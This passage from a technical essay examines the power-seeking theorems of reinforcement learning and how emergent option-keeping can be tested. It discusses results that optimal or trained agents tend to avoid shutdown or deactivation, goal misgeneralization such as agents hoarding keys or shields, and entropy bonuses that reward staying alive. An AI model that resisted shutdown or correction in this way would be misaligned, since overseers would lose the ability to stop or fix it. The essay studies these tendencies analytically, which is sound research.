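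The result also concerns where agents finish, so it may not predict what they do on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay on that spot for good, but they may cross it constantly. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave a terminal state, so agents that tend not to finish there also tend not to go there at all. The same reasoning applies to a Pac-Man player about to walk into a ghost.

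In an earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues quantified this in a small textbook environment with eleven places to stay, one of which represents deactivation. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, 10/11 of reward functions make it optimal for a sufficiently patient agent to avoid deactivation. That fraction doesn't depend on how complicated it is to avoid deactivation, because an optimal policy includes whatever steps are needed. For a learning agent, the complexity of those steps could determine whether it learns to avoid deactivation.

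We can use long-run patterns to predict an action only if the environment has a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### When more POWER is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than the alternative and still be less likely to be optimal, as Turner and colleagues show in their Appendix B. In their example, rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

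In one layout with these numbers, an agent can go from the start to a lobby or straight to an inner room. From the lobby, it can stay forever or walk on into the inner room, which has two permanent exits. The agent can settle in three places from the lobby (the lobby itself and the two exits) but only two from the inner room, so the lobby's POWER is 3/4 and the inner room's is 2/3.

But the agent has a reason to enter the lobby only if the lobby is the best of the three places. Otherwise, it can reach the best exit faster by skipping the lobby. Entering the lobby therefore has only a one-third probability of being optimal. The lobby still raises POWER, because POWER is an average of how well the agent could do, and the lobby adds one more place that might be good.

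Neither main result covers this choice. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the route through the lobby takes an extra step to reach each exit. Theorem 6.13 applies to long-run patterns, but both exits can be reached after either action, so the choice doesn't change which long-run patterns are available.

A similar mismatch can occur when the agent is impatient. In another example from the earlier version, γ = 0.12 and high rewards are more likely than low ones. Moving to a state with no further choices is then optimal about 91 per cent of the time, although the alternative leads to a state with more POWER.

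An experimenter therefore has two predictions to test: that the agent moves to states with more POWER, and that it does what is optimal for most rewards. These are the same in the two-door world, but in the lobby example an agent that satisfies one will violate the other. In an environment like the lobby, a rise in measured POWER would be weak evidence for the theorems, because the optimal policy usually leads to states with less POWER.

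### Decision-makers that aren't optimal

All of this assumes optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace that assumption with one about how decisions respond to a change of parameter. Their decision-maker takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, which determines its probabilities of choosing an outcome from a smaller set A or a larger set B. It is *retargetable* from A to B if one fixed swap turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if there are n such swaps, the resulting parameters are all under consideration, and different swaps never produce the same parameter. In each orbit, parameters that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

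The proof repeats the swap argument n times. Each parameter that favours A has n different partners that favour B, and no two parameters that favour A share a partner. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with a Pac-Man player that can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death by ghost is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four.

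Retargetability is a much weaker requirement than optimality. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome meets it, because if the four exits have different rewards, the lowest is beyond the hall in three cases out of four. An agent that ignores its reward and goes to a random exit also meets it, because no parameter makes it favour the smaller set. Seeing many agents finish beyond the hall therefore wouldn't show that they were maximizing anything. The result doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left whatever the reward, because that agent isn't retargetable.

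Choosing a random destination is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen place and randomly turning the steering wheel. In the two-door world, an agent that picks one of the four exits at random goes right 75 per cent of the time, while one that tosses a coin to choose a door goes right 50 per cent of the time.

### Montezuma's Revenge

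Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and rarely scores points. Their analysis is a mathematical argument about kinds of algorithm, with no new training runs.

On the first move, the player has five actions, one of which is going down the ladder. If a decision-maker takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reward functions that favour one of the other four actions outnumber those that favour going down by at least four to one. But if every action except going down led to death, most reward functions over *later outcomes* would favour going down. These opposite predictions differ only in whether rewards are swapped between actions or between outcomes. In the two-door world, the ratio is one to one if rewards are swapped between the two acts of opening a door, and three to one if they are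 swapped between exits. Anyone who derives a prediction from the theorem therefore has to state what is being swapped, and "keeping options open" normally refers to outcomes.

To predict whether the player leaves the first room, suppose the reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since they can show other rooms, scores and collections of items. If the agent always gets its highest-reward screen, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying, where n is the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside it, rounded down.

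Real learning algorithms may not find those screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds up fixed values for the items the player is holding at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method known for its Atari results, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward. Changing the item values can't redirect it, so it isn't retargetable in this sense and the result doesn't apply to it.

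A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If it stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli also list a sword and a key together among the reachable collections. An agent that could get both would leave for any positive values, so the condition is even easier to satisfy. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built for hard exploration problems, to be even more retargetable because it can discover most of the level.

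From this they speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will show stronger tendencies of this kind. If so, as agents get better at exploring, more of them should leave the first room, across many different rewards. Comparing a weak and a strong agent on the game's normal score wouldn't test this, because that score already includes points for items in other rooms.

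Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish retargetability, a property of the training process, from power-seeking, a property of the policy it produces. To check for retargetability, a researcher has to train with several different rewards, because studying one finished agent is not enough.

### Goals that fit the training

Training doesn't draw a goal from all possible rewards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to build this into the theory. They assume that the agent learns a goal that can be represented as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent took the best action in every state it visited during training.

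Their illustration is CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. Nobody can tell them apart until the coin is moved. When other researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the rest lead to other new states. The shutdown state is also new and gives its reward once. Some of the other new states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time.

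If shutting down is optimal for some compatible goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any recurrent state the agent could visit often enough. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these recurrent states makes shutdown no longer optimal, because the agent can now collect the larger reward many times by staying on and would get only the smaller one by shutting down. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap doesn't affect any action the agent took there, and the new goal is still compatible. With n such recurrent states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

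In the running example, suppose a shutdown switch replaces the side room behind the left door, and the agent learned its goal in another building. The agent reaches any exit beyond the hall on its second step and stays there, so the discounted number of visits is γ/(1−γ). When γ is above 0.5, this number exceeds 1, so all three exits count as recurrent states of the required kind, and the agent goes right under at least three quarters of the compatible goals.

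The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept. Most goals in the compatible set assign arbitrary rewards to unseen states, so an agent with such a goal would behave erratically when the coin moved. The actual agent carried on towards the end of the level, which suggests that training favours goals that extend familiar patterns. Turner and Tadepalli raise a more basic doubt in a footnote, pointing out that reward can shape a network without becoming what the network tries to maximize.

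Because of the last condition, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't cover most reports of emergent option-keeping, which describe an agent in the environment where it was trained or in one that shares many states with it. The theorem would apply to a test that moved the agent to an entirely new environment, and would give a definite prediction there.

### How far power can rank choices

Tarsney models the agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, rather than a Markov decision process with discounted rewards. The agent cares only about the final outcome. At each position in the tree, it has a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that its available strategies could produce. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that rules out no utility function. Rearranging a function's utilities among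 the outcomes doesn't change its probability, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

A way of ranking positions can then be a convergent goal in three strengths. It is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney proves how strong a conclusion each of four definitions of "more power" supports:

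| The more powerful position offers | Strongest guaranteed convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some others (inclusion) | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to move beyond each in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

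Inclusion covers some familiar cases. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which should lead to much the same lottery as being destroyed, and it has other choices as well. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Under interiority, every agent that isn't wholly indifferent will accept some small risk to reach the position with the larger set of lotteries. Both relations are rare in practice, since most real choices close off some options.

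The two-door world shows how little is left after that. The hall doesn't offer exit 1, so inclusion fails, and only the third relation holds, by relabelling exit 1 as exit 2. This guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go right as left. If no two exits have the same utility, the actual probability of going right is 75 per cent, but that figure comes from counting the exits in this layout.

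Tarsney gives a case where the third relation brings no advantage. The first branch leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch offers more lotteries, but both differ from the first branch only in shifting probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. The agent therefore takes the first branch if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and these two preferences are equally likely.

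Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and remain even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes and two machines. The first machine lets the agent rule out one outcome, then picks among the other three at random. The second lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. With the first machine it can rule out the bad outcome, so it expects a value of 1, compared with 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, and expects 1/3 from the first machine and 1/2 from the second. The machines therefore give different kinds of power, since the first is better for avoiding the worst outcome and the second for securing the best. Either kind of agent could be the more common one in a population that favours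 no outcome over another, so whichever machine a definition of power ranks higher, most agents in some permitted population will choose the other.

The ambiguity shrinks as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in Tarsney's framework, whether easy or hard to please, can do better than that. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so almost absolute power is almost as attractive. In the two-door world, adding a door from the hall to exit 1 would let an agent in the hall reach any exit. Going right would then be optimal for all four placements of the reward, though the left door would tie with it when the reward was at exit 1. It is harder to predict from power alone what an agent will do when it has many rivals and can't get close to that much control.

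### What to check in an environment

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how these theorems bear on existential risk. What they predict for a particular experiment is a narrower question, and a researcher can usually answer most of it from the environment's rules before training an agent.

1. **The states.** Turner and colleagues' proofs need a finite MDP whose full state the agent can observe. Turner and Tadepalli's version can work with a finite set of final observations, but they don't see how to apply it to infinite worlds that the agent observes only in part.

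2. **The fork.** There must be a choice that the agent can't simply reverse. If it could walk back from the side room to the start, both doors would eventually lead to all four exits, and the long-run theorem would no longer separate them.

3. **The copy.** The researcher has to name a swap that turns everything available on the smaller side into something available on the larger. "There seems to be more over there" isn't enough. If the copy matches step by step and the other conditions of Proposition 6.9 hold, the prediction covers every discount rate. If only the final resting places match, it covers average reward, and so only very patient agents.

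4. **The rewards.** The swapped reward function has to belong to the set under study. Suppose every agent in an experiment pays an energy cost in the hall and none in the side room. A swap would move that cost to the side room, which no reward in the experiment does, so the count doesn't carry over.

5. **The agent.** An optimal agent responds to a swapped reward by definition. With a trained agent, someone has to show that changing the reward really does redirect it to the larger side. If it never finds the hall's exits, as DQN never finds the second room in Montezuma's Revenge, then its behaviour has no bearing on the theorem.

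6. **The new situation.** A prediction from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem needs a test state from which no training state is reachable, together with their assumptions about how the agent came by its goal. A new starting position in a familiar level doesn't qualify.

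## Working out what ordinary training would produce

Ordinary training pushes an agent towards the behaviour that earns the most reward on average over the episodes it meets. In a small world, we can calculate that behaviour without counting how many rearrangements of the rewards would favour it. Sometimes the behaviour includes keeping options open. When it does, we learn little about the power-seeking theorems from seeing the agent keep its options open, because the task alone would have produced this.

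### When the agent learns its goal late

Suppose each training episode draws a task i with probability pᵢ, and each task has its own reward function. The agent first makes a choice it can't undo, and only then finds out which task it has. If it then acts as well as possible, it earns the optimal value of its new state s for that task. At the moment of choice it doesn't know the task, so its best policy is to pick the state with the highest average:

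$$\bar V(s)=\sum_i p_i\,V^*_i(s,\gamma)$$

Turner and colleagues build POWER from this same average. If 𝒟 is the distribution of training tasks, rearranging their definition gives

$$\bar V(s)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[R(s)]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)$$

When the available states have the same average immediate reward, the two quantities rank them identically. An agent trained this way therefore maximises POWER for its own training tasks, but only because that earns the most task reward.

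In the two-door world, suppose each episode puts a reward of 1 at one of the four exits, chosen with equal probability, and nothing at the others. The hall's POWER for these tasks is 3/4 and the side room's is 1/4. (The side room's earlier score of 1/2 came from a distribution in which every exit gave some reward.) An agent that learns its goal on entering a room should always go right, and will succeed in 75 per cent of episodes. An agent that learns its goal at the start always succeeds, and goes right only in the 75 per cent of episodes where the goal is on that side. This second agent isn't keeping options open, yet it goes right three times as often as left, which is exactly the theorem's ratio.

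The answer changes with the task frequencies and with the time at which the agent learns its goal:

| Chance that the goal is exit 1, 2, 3 or 4 (%) | Told at the start | Told inside the room | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | Right in 75% of episodes; always succeeds | Always right; succeeds in 75% | Any exit; succeeds in 25% |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | Right in 60% of episodes; always succeeds | Always right; succeeds in 60% | Exit 1; succeeds in 40% |
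| 70, 10, 10, 10 | Right in 30% of episodes; always succeeds | Always left; succeeds in 70% | Exit 1; succeeds in 70% |

With the 40 per cent distribution, task reward alone produces real option-keeping. Exit 1 is the most likely goal, so an agent that never learns its goal heads straight for it. An agent that will learn its goal in the room gives up exit 1 for three less likely exits, because it can then choose among them.

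With the 70 per cent distribution, the same kind of agent goes left. Empowerment is still higher in the hall, and so is POWER under uniform rewards. A researcher using either measure would conclude that the agent was throwing options away, although it is maximising POWER for the tasks it gets (0.7 on the left, 0.3 on the right). The agent's preference switches when exit 1 is the goal in half of all tasks.

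Economists knew this formula long before anyone applied it to trained agents. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a menu now and one item from it later, and who never prefer part of a menu to the whole. Kreps proved that such people can be described as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In the version Sadowski writes out, a menu's value is a weighted sum of the value of its best item under each possible future taste, which is the average above with tastes in place of tasks. People can fit this description without being uncertain about their tastes, so an agent's option-keeping is weak evidence that its training hid the goal.

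In the power-seeking theorems, each agent has one reward function from the start. Turner and colleagues mention that an observer may not know which one the agent will optimise, but say their results don't depend on this. In training where the goal isn't given until late, the agent itself doesn't know the goal at first, and task frequencies replace the equal counting of reward functions.

Most training provides little of this incentive because the world resets after each task, so the agent loses nothing by leaving it damaged. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds the incentive explicitly, by giving the agent a bonus for how quickly it could reach a randomly chosen goal from the state in which it leaves the world. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because future tasks that need the vase become impossible. The bonus can also give the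 agent a reason to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent has a reason to take it away, because eating it would make future tasks involving the food impossible. Krakovna and colleagues removed this reason by giving credit only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. If an agent were trained on one task after another in the same world, without resets, and its return included the later rewards, ordinary training would create much the same incentive, probably including the reason to interfere.

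### Waiting for information

An agent can also know its goal exactly but be unsure about the world. Suppose exit 1 is worth 0.6 for certain, exit 3 is worth 1 or nothing with equal probability, and the other exits are worth nothing. An agent that has to choose at once goes left, since 0.6 is more than the average of 0.5.

Now suppose the agent can wait at the start for one step, after which a lamp shows whether exit 3 has the prize. Half the time it will go right and get 1, and otherwise it will go left and get 0.6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8γ, which is more than 0.6 when γ is above 0.75. At γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.12 by waiting. If the lamp is broken, waiting is worth only 0.54, so the agent should go left immediately. If it could leave exit 1 again without penalty, it could collect the reward there while it waited for the lamp.

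Waiting has value when a choice is irreversible and relevant information will arrive in time. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, analysed such decisions in economics in 1974. A developer who holds off building on a wild valley can still build next year, but can't restore the valley after building. Replacing the unknown benefits with their averages leaves out this difference and makes building look better than it is.

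The mathematics is the same as for a late goal, with possible worlds in place of possible tasks. But a single reward function is enough to produce the behaviour, so the explanation does not involve counting reward functions. The prize's location must also vary between training episodes. Otherwise the agent can memorise it and learns nothing new from the lamp.

### Subgoals that outlive their use

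Planning afresh for every task takes a lot of computation, and a learner can avoid much of it when tasks share a step. If the two-door world had a key at the start and all four exits were locked, the key would be worth picking up whatever the goal. The learner could store a high value for having the key, then pick it up without working out what it is for. If somebody then unlocked the exits, a planner would leave the key, but a learner relying on the stored value would still pick it up.

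Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found behaviour like this in a maze with keys and chests. They rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display, which suggests it was responding to the sight of keys rather than to their use in opening chests.

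An agent can likewise keep protecting itself after protection stops being useful. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent gathers apples while monsters attack it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, and got fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200. Someone who saw only the agent trained on 25 steps might have concluded that it had a general drive to survive.

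In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents mainly on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, then tested them on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents given standard training put too much effort into collecting keys unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had surplus keys. A theorem in the paper explains why rare exceptions may not remove this habit. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1 per cent of the training mazes have surplus keys, ignoring the difference lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can leave the habit in place.

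They also tried methods that concentrate on mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. These usually needed fewer surplus-key mazes, and the most flexible method was robust at every nonzero share of these mazes tested when it knew the best possible scores. When it estimated them from the agent's past scores, it did worse than standard training in this environment. High scores in surplus-key mazes were hard to reach by chance, so the method underestimated the regret there.

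Language models can show a similar attraction to keys without any training on the maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid laid out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Mirroring and rotating their ordinary grids made no significant difference, so a preference for one side is an unlikely explanation. The model may have learned from text that keys are worth having, but this experiment can't distinguish a stored value from an association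 between words.

The maze experiments don't settle that question either. They show that agents keep gathering things that used to be useful, but either a stored value or a simple habit of approaching keys would explain this. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent's actions didn't match its reward estimates. Their agents have one network that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the place where its estimate was highest. Stored values are therefore not a reliable guide to what such an agent will do.

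Some learners store subgoal values by design, which makes the effect easier to trace. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) describes a learner in a world of several rooms where a lava pool appears partway through. The stored values fell faster or slower depending on where the designers had placed the subgoals. With one placement, the drop in value never spread beyond the room with the lava. With another, even before the lava appeared, the learner settled on a slightly longer path because a subgoal lay along it.

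What a learner stores also affects how easily it can adapt to a new goal. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that stored values are brittle because they combine a fact about the world with a particular reward. They propose storing predictions of where and when a routine such as fetching a key will end, and how likely it is to succeed. An agent could then reuse the routine for any task that needs a key and skip it for the rest. If its goal changed, an agent that had stored only "the right door is worth 0.75" would have to relearn that number, but storing "the right door leads to the hall" would let it decide again at once.

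An agent that gathers useless keys is not following an optimal policy for its task, so the theorems about optimal policies don't predict its behaviour, even if an onlooker would describe it as seeking power.

### Bonuses for acting at random

Many training methods pay agents for variety in their actions, to stop them from settling too early on one way of doing things. The usual measure is the entropy H of the agent's choice. The objective of soft actor-critic, a widely used method set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), adds this entropy to the reward at every step, with a weight *a*:

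$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+a\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

If the n actions in a state lead to values Q₁ to Qₙ, the best the agent can do under this objective is

$$V(s)=a\,\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{Q_j/a}$$

When all n actions are equally good, with value Q, this becomes Q + *a* ln n. The bonus therefore grows with the number of good alternatives. It shrinks towards zero if one action is far better than the rest.

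The hall has a bonus of *a* ln 3, or about 1.10*a*, and the side room has none. With four equally good exits and γ near 1, an agent trained on this objective goes right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the size of *a*. Without the bonus, both doors would be equally good. The bonus can outweigh a real difference in reward. If exit 1 gives a reward of 1, the other exits give 0.9 and *a* is 0.2, the agent still goes right about 65 per cent of the time, although every exit there gives less reward.

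The entropy bonus is close to an empowerment reward. Belikov writes the information shared between an agent's action and its next state, under its current policy, as the entropy of the action minus the uncertainty about the action that remains once the next state is known. If each action leads to a different state, no uncertainty remains and the shared information equals the entropy. In the hall, both reach ln 3 when the agent chooses evenly. They differ when several actions have the same effect. If the side room's only exit had three handles, an agent that chose evenly among them would earn the full entropy bonus there, but its empowerment would be zero.

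The entropy bonus is also related to hidden goals. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) considered an agent that never learns its goal but may keep trying until it succeeds. If the agent must use the same random policy on every attempt, the best such policy chooses each path with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the path is correct. They proved that, where such a policy exists, training with an entropy bonus and a suitable reward function produces it. For the task distribution in which exit 1 is the goal 70 per cent of the time, the best policy picks exit 1 on 47 per cent of attempts and goes right on 53 per cent. An agent that had only one attempt and learned its goal inside the room would always go left.

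The entropy bonus also rewards survival, because it stops when the episode ends. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) showed this in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* with a chain of five positions, where each step has a reward of −0.05 and only reaching the far end stops the episode. With the bonus weighted at 0.2, acting at random earned about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained a net 0.09 for every step it didn't finish. It hardly ever learned to finish while that weight stayed fixed. They then trained a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points for falling. After about a million steps, it started doing the splits, which kept it upright and collecting the bonus until the time limit. An observer who didn't know about the bonus could easily conclude that the robot had learned to protect itself.

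An entropy term doesn't always have this effect. Yu and colleagues distinguish a bonus that is included in the agent's estimates of future reward from a term that only makes its current choice more random. Three other training methods, A3C, A2C and MPO, use entropy in the second way. In the example with exits worth 1 and 0.9, such a method would send the agent right about 38 per cent of the time instead of 65, because the extra exits would not raise the hall's estimated value.

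Rewards learned from people's choices can also favour keeping options open. People often prefer behaviour that ends in a promising position, and a system that learns from their choices without allowing for this will treat the position as good in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved that even slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent must pass through a halfway state that carries a penalty to reach a large prize, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the learned reward gives a twentieth of the prize for each step in the halfway state. If a full round trip takes more than 21 steps, the agent earns more of that reward by staying halfway forever. It keeps the prize within reach but never takes it, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

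### Checking the training set-up

Before calling option-keeping emergent, a researcher should read the whole training objective, including terms in the learning algorithm that the task description may leave out. If there is an entropy term, the researcher should mainly check whether it enters the estimates of future reward. The researcher should also look for rewards for each step survived, penalties for dying, rewards for intermediate steps, rewards learned from people, and the self reward-play used to train agents in XLand, a family of simulated 3D games.

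A bonus with a small weight can exceed the task reward because it accumulates. With a weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always has four equally safe actions can collect a discounted total of 0.01 × ln 4 / (1 − 0.99), or about 1.39, which is more than a single reward of 1 for finishing the task. The final weight can also be misleading if the weight changed during training. In the robot experiment, the bonus had become very small after two million steps, yet the robot took a long time to unlearn the splits. Reports should therefore give the weight throughout training.

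The most direct check is to retrain the agent without the bonus and change nothing else. Yu and colleagues did this by removing entropy from the estimates of future reward while keeping it in the choice of actions, and their agents performed as well or better in most tests. They also tried subtracting the bonus's running average, so that it no longer rewarded longer episodes overall. This is a good check on survival but a poor one on the choice of rooms, because subtracting the same amount everywhere still leaves the hall ahead of the side room by *a* ln 3. Only removing the bonus eliminates the reward for extra exits.

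Even without any bonus, the task may favour keeping options open. The researcher needs to know when the agent learned its goal, how often each goal came up, what else the agent could still find out, and whether the world was reset between tasks. With those facts, the researcher can often calculate what the task reward favours, as in the two-door world. If the reward favours going right, an agent that goes right has learned its task, though its behaviour can still count as emergent. It would be more surprising if the agent went right when both the task and the training method favoured going left.

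## Training an agent on an empowerment reward

An agent trained only on an empowerment reward has no outside task, and it keeps its options open because its designer pays it to.

In *Keep Your Options Open*, an early statement of the idea, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) observed that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. They proposed empowerment as one measure that could guide an agent before it has any particular goal.

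One experiment tested empowerment on a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller can push the cart left or right and has no instruction to keep the pole up. It chooses the push that leads to the state with more empowerment, calculated over ten further pushes and counting only the pole's final angle. This is enough to balance the pole. Near the upright position, different pushes leave the pole at many different angles. Past a critical tilt, the pole falls whatever the controller does, and empowerment is zero. An agent with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right if someone later asks for that, but an agent with a fallen pole can't raise it again.

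A few states have slightly more empowerment (0.07 bits) than the upright one. The pole leans to one side in these states but is already swinging back. The controller never reaches them because no sequence of pushes leads there. The behavior an empowerment reward produces therefore depends on which states the agent can reach and hold, as well as on which states score highest.

### Exact calculation in small worlds

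An exact calculation starts from the probability of each end state after each possible sequence of actions. What remains is to find the mixture of sequences that sends the most information. The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which starts with any mixture that includes every sequence and improves it in rounds:

$$p_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;p_k(a)\,\exp\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s'\mid a)\,\big\|\,p_k(s')\big]\Big)$$

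Here a is a whole sequence of actions, and p_k(s′) is how often the current mixture leads to the end state s′. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each round raises the probability of sequences with unusual results and lowers the probability of sequences that duplicate one another.

Suppose the hall in the two-door world had four handles, two of which opened exit 2. An agent that chose evenly among the handles would leave by exit 2 half the time, and its choice would carry 1.5 bits of information about the exit. One round of the algorithm makes each duplicate handle half as likely as each of the other two, so the probabilities become 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The three exits are then equally likely, and the information reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits.

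The designer can then use each state's empowerment as its reward and apply any ordinary reinforcement learning method. With a one-step horizon, the agent goes right in the two-door world. It then has no preference among exits 2, 3 and 4, because empowerment is zero beyond each of them.

An empowerment reward can stop guiding the agent if the horizon is too long. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, calculated exact empowerment for every square of a small grid. At 32 steps the agent could get from almost any square to almost any other, so nearly all squares scored the same. They instead summed empowerment over many horizons, giving less weight to the longer ones. Agents trained on empowerment with long horizons then learned later tasks from less data.

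Calculating empowerment exactly soon takes too much computation. An agent with five actions has almost ten million possible ten-step sequences. The number of states can grow even faster. For example, a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

### Guessing the actions from the result

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the enumeration by training a neural network to guess which actions the agent had taken. This network, the *decoder*, sees the state before the actions and the state after them. Its guesses q give a lower bound on the information that the actions send:

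$$I(a;s'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(a\mid s)+\mathbb E\big[\log q(a\mid s,s')\big]$$

The first term is the variety of the agent's actions, and the second is a penalty for wrong or uncertain guesses. Suppose the agent in the ordinary hall chooses evenly among the three exits. A decoder that always identifies the choice incurs no penalty, so the bound equals the true 1.58 bits. The bound falls to 1.26 bits if the decoder gives the correct choice a probability of 80 per cent, and to 0 if the decoder is untrained and guesses evenly. With a poor decoder, the bound therefore underestimates a state's empowerment.

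The bound is useful because the agent can estimate it without knowing the world's transition probabilities, just by acting and recording what happens. Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the agent's practice towards action sequences that the decoder can identify.

Mohamed and Rezende could compare their empowerment estimates with exact values in small worlds of at most 400 states. In a two-room world, the estimates explained 90 per cent of the variation in true empowerment. The places with the highest estimates also had the highest true empowerment, which matters more for behaviour. These places were the middle of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room, and the area near the doors between two rooms.

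In worlds too large for exact calculation, the agent always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest estimated empowerment. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards. Another agent walled itself off from spreading lava, and a third fled from a predator. Omohundro and Bostrom expected this sort of behaviour from agents with almost any goal, but here the reward directly favoured it.

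### What a state allows and what a set of skills achieves

In this method the agent practices fixed sequences of actions, chosen before it sees any of the results. An agent that can react usually has more control, so later methods replace the sequences with *skills*, which are ways of behaving that respond to what happens, such as "walk to the left wall". One policy can carry out many skills if it receives a label z as an extra input and behaves differently for each label.

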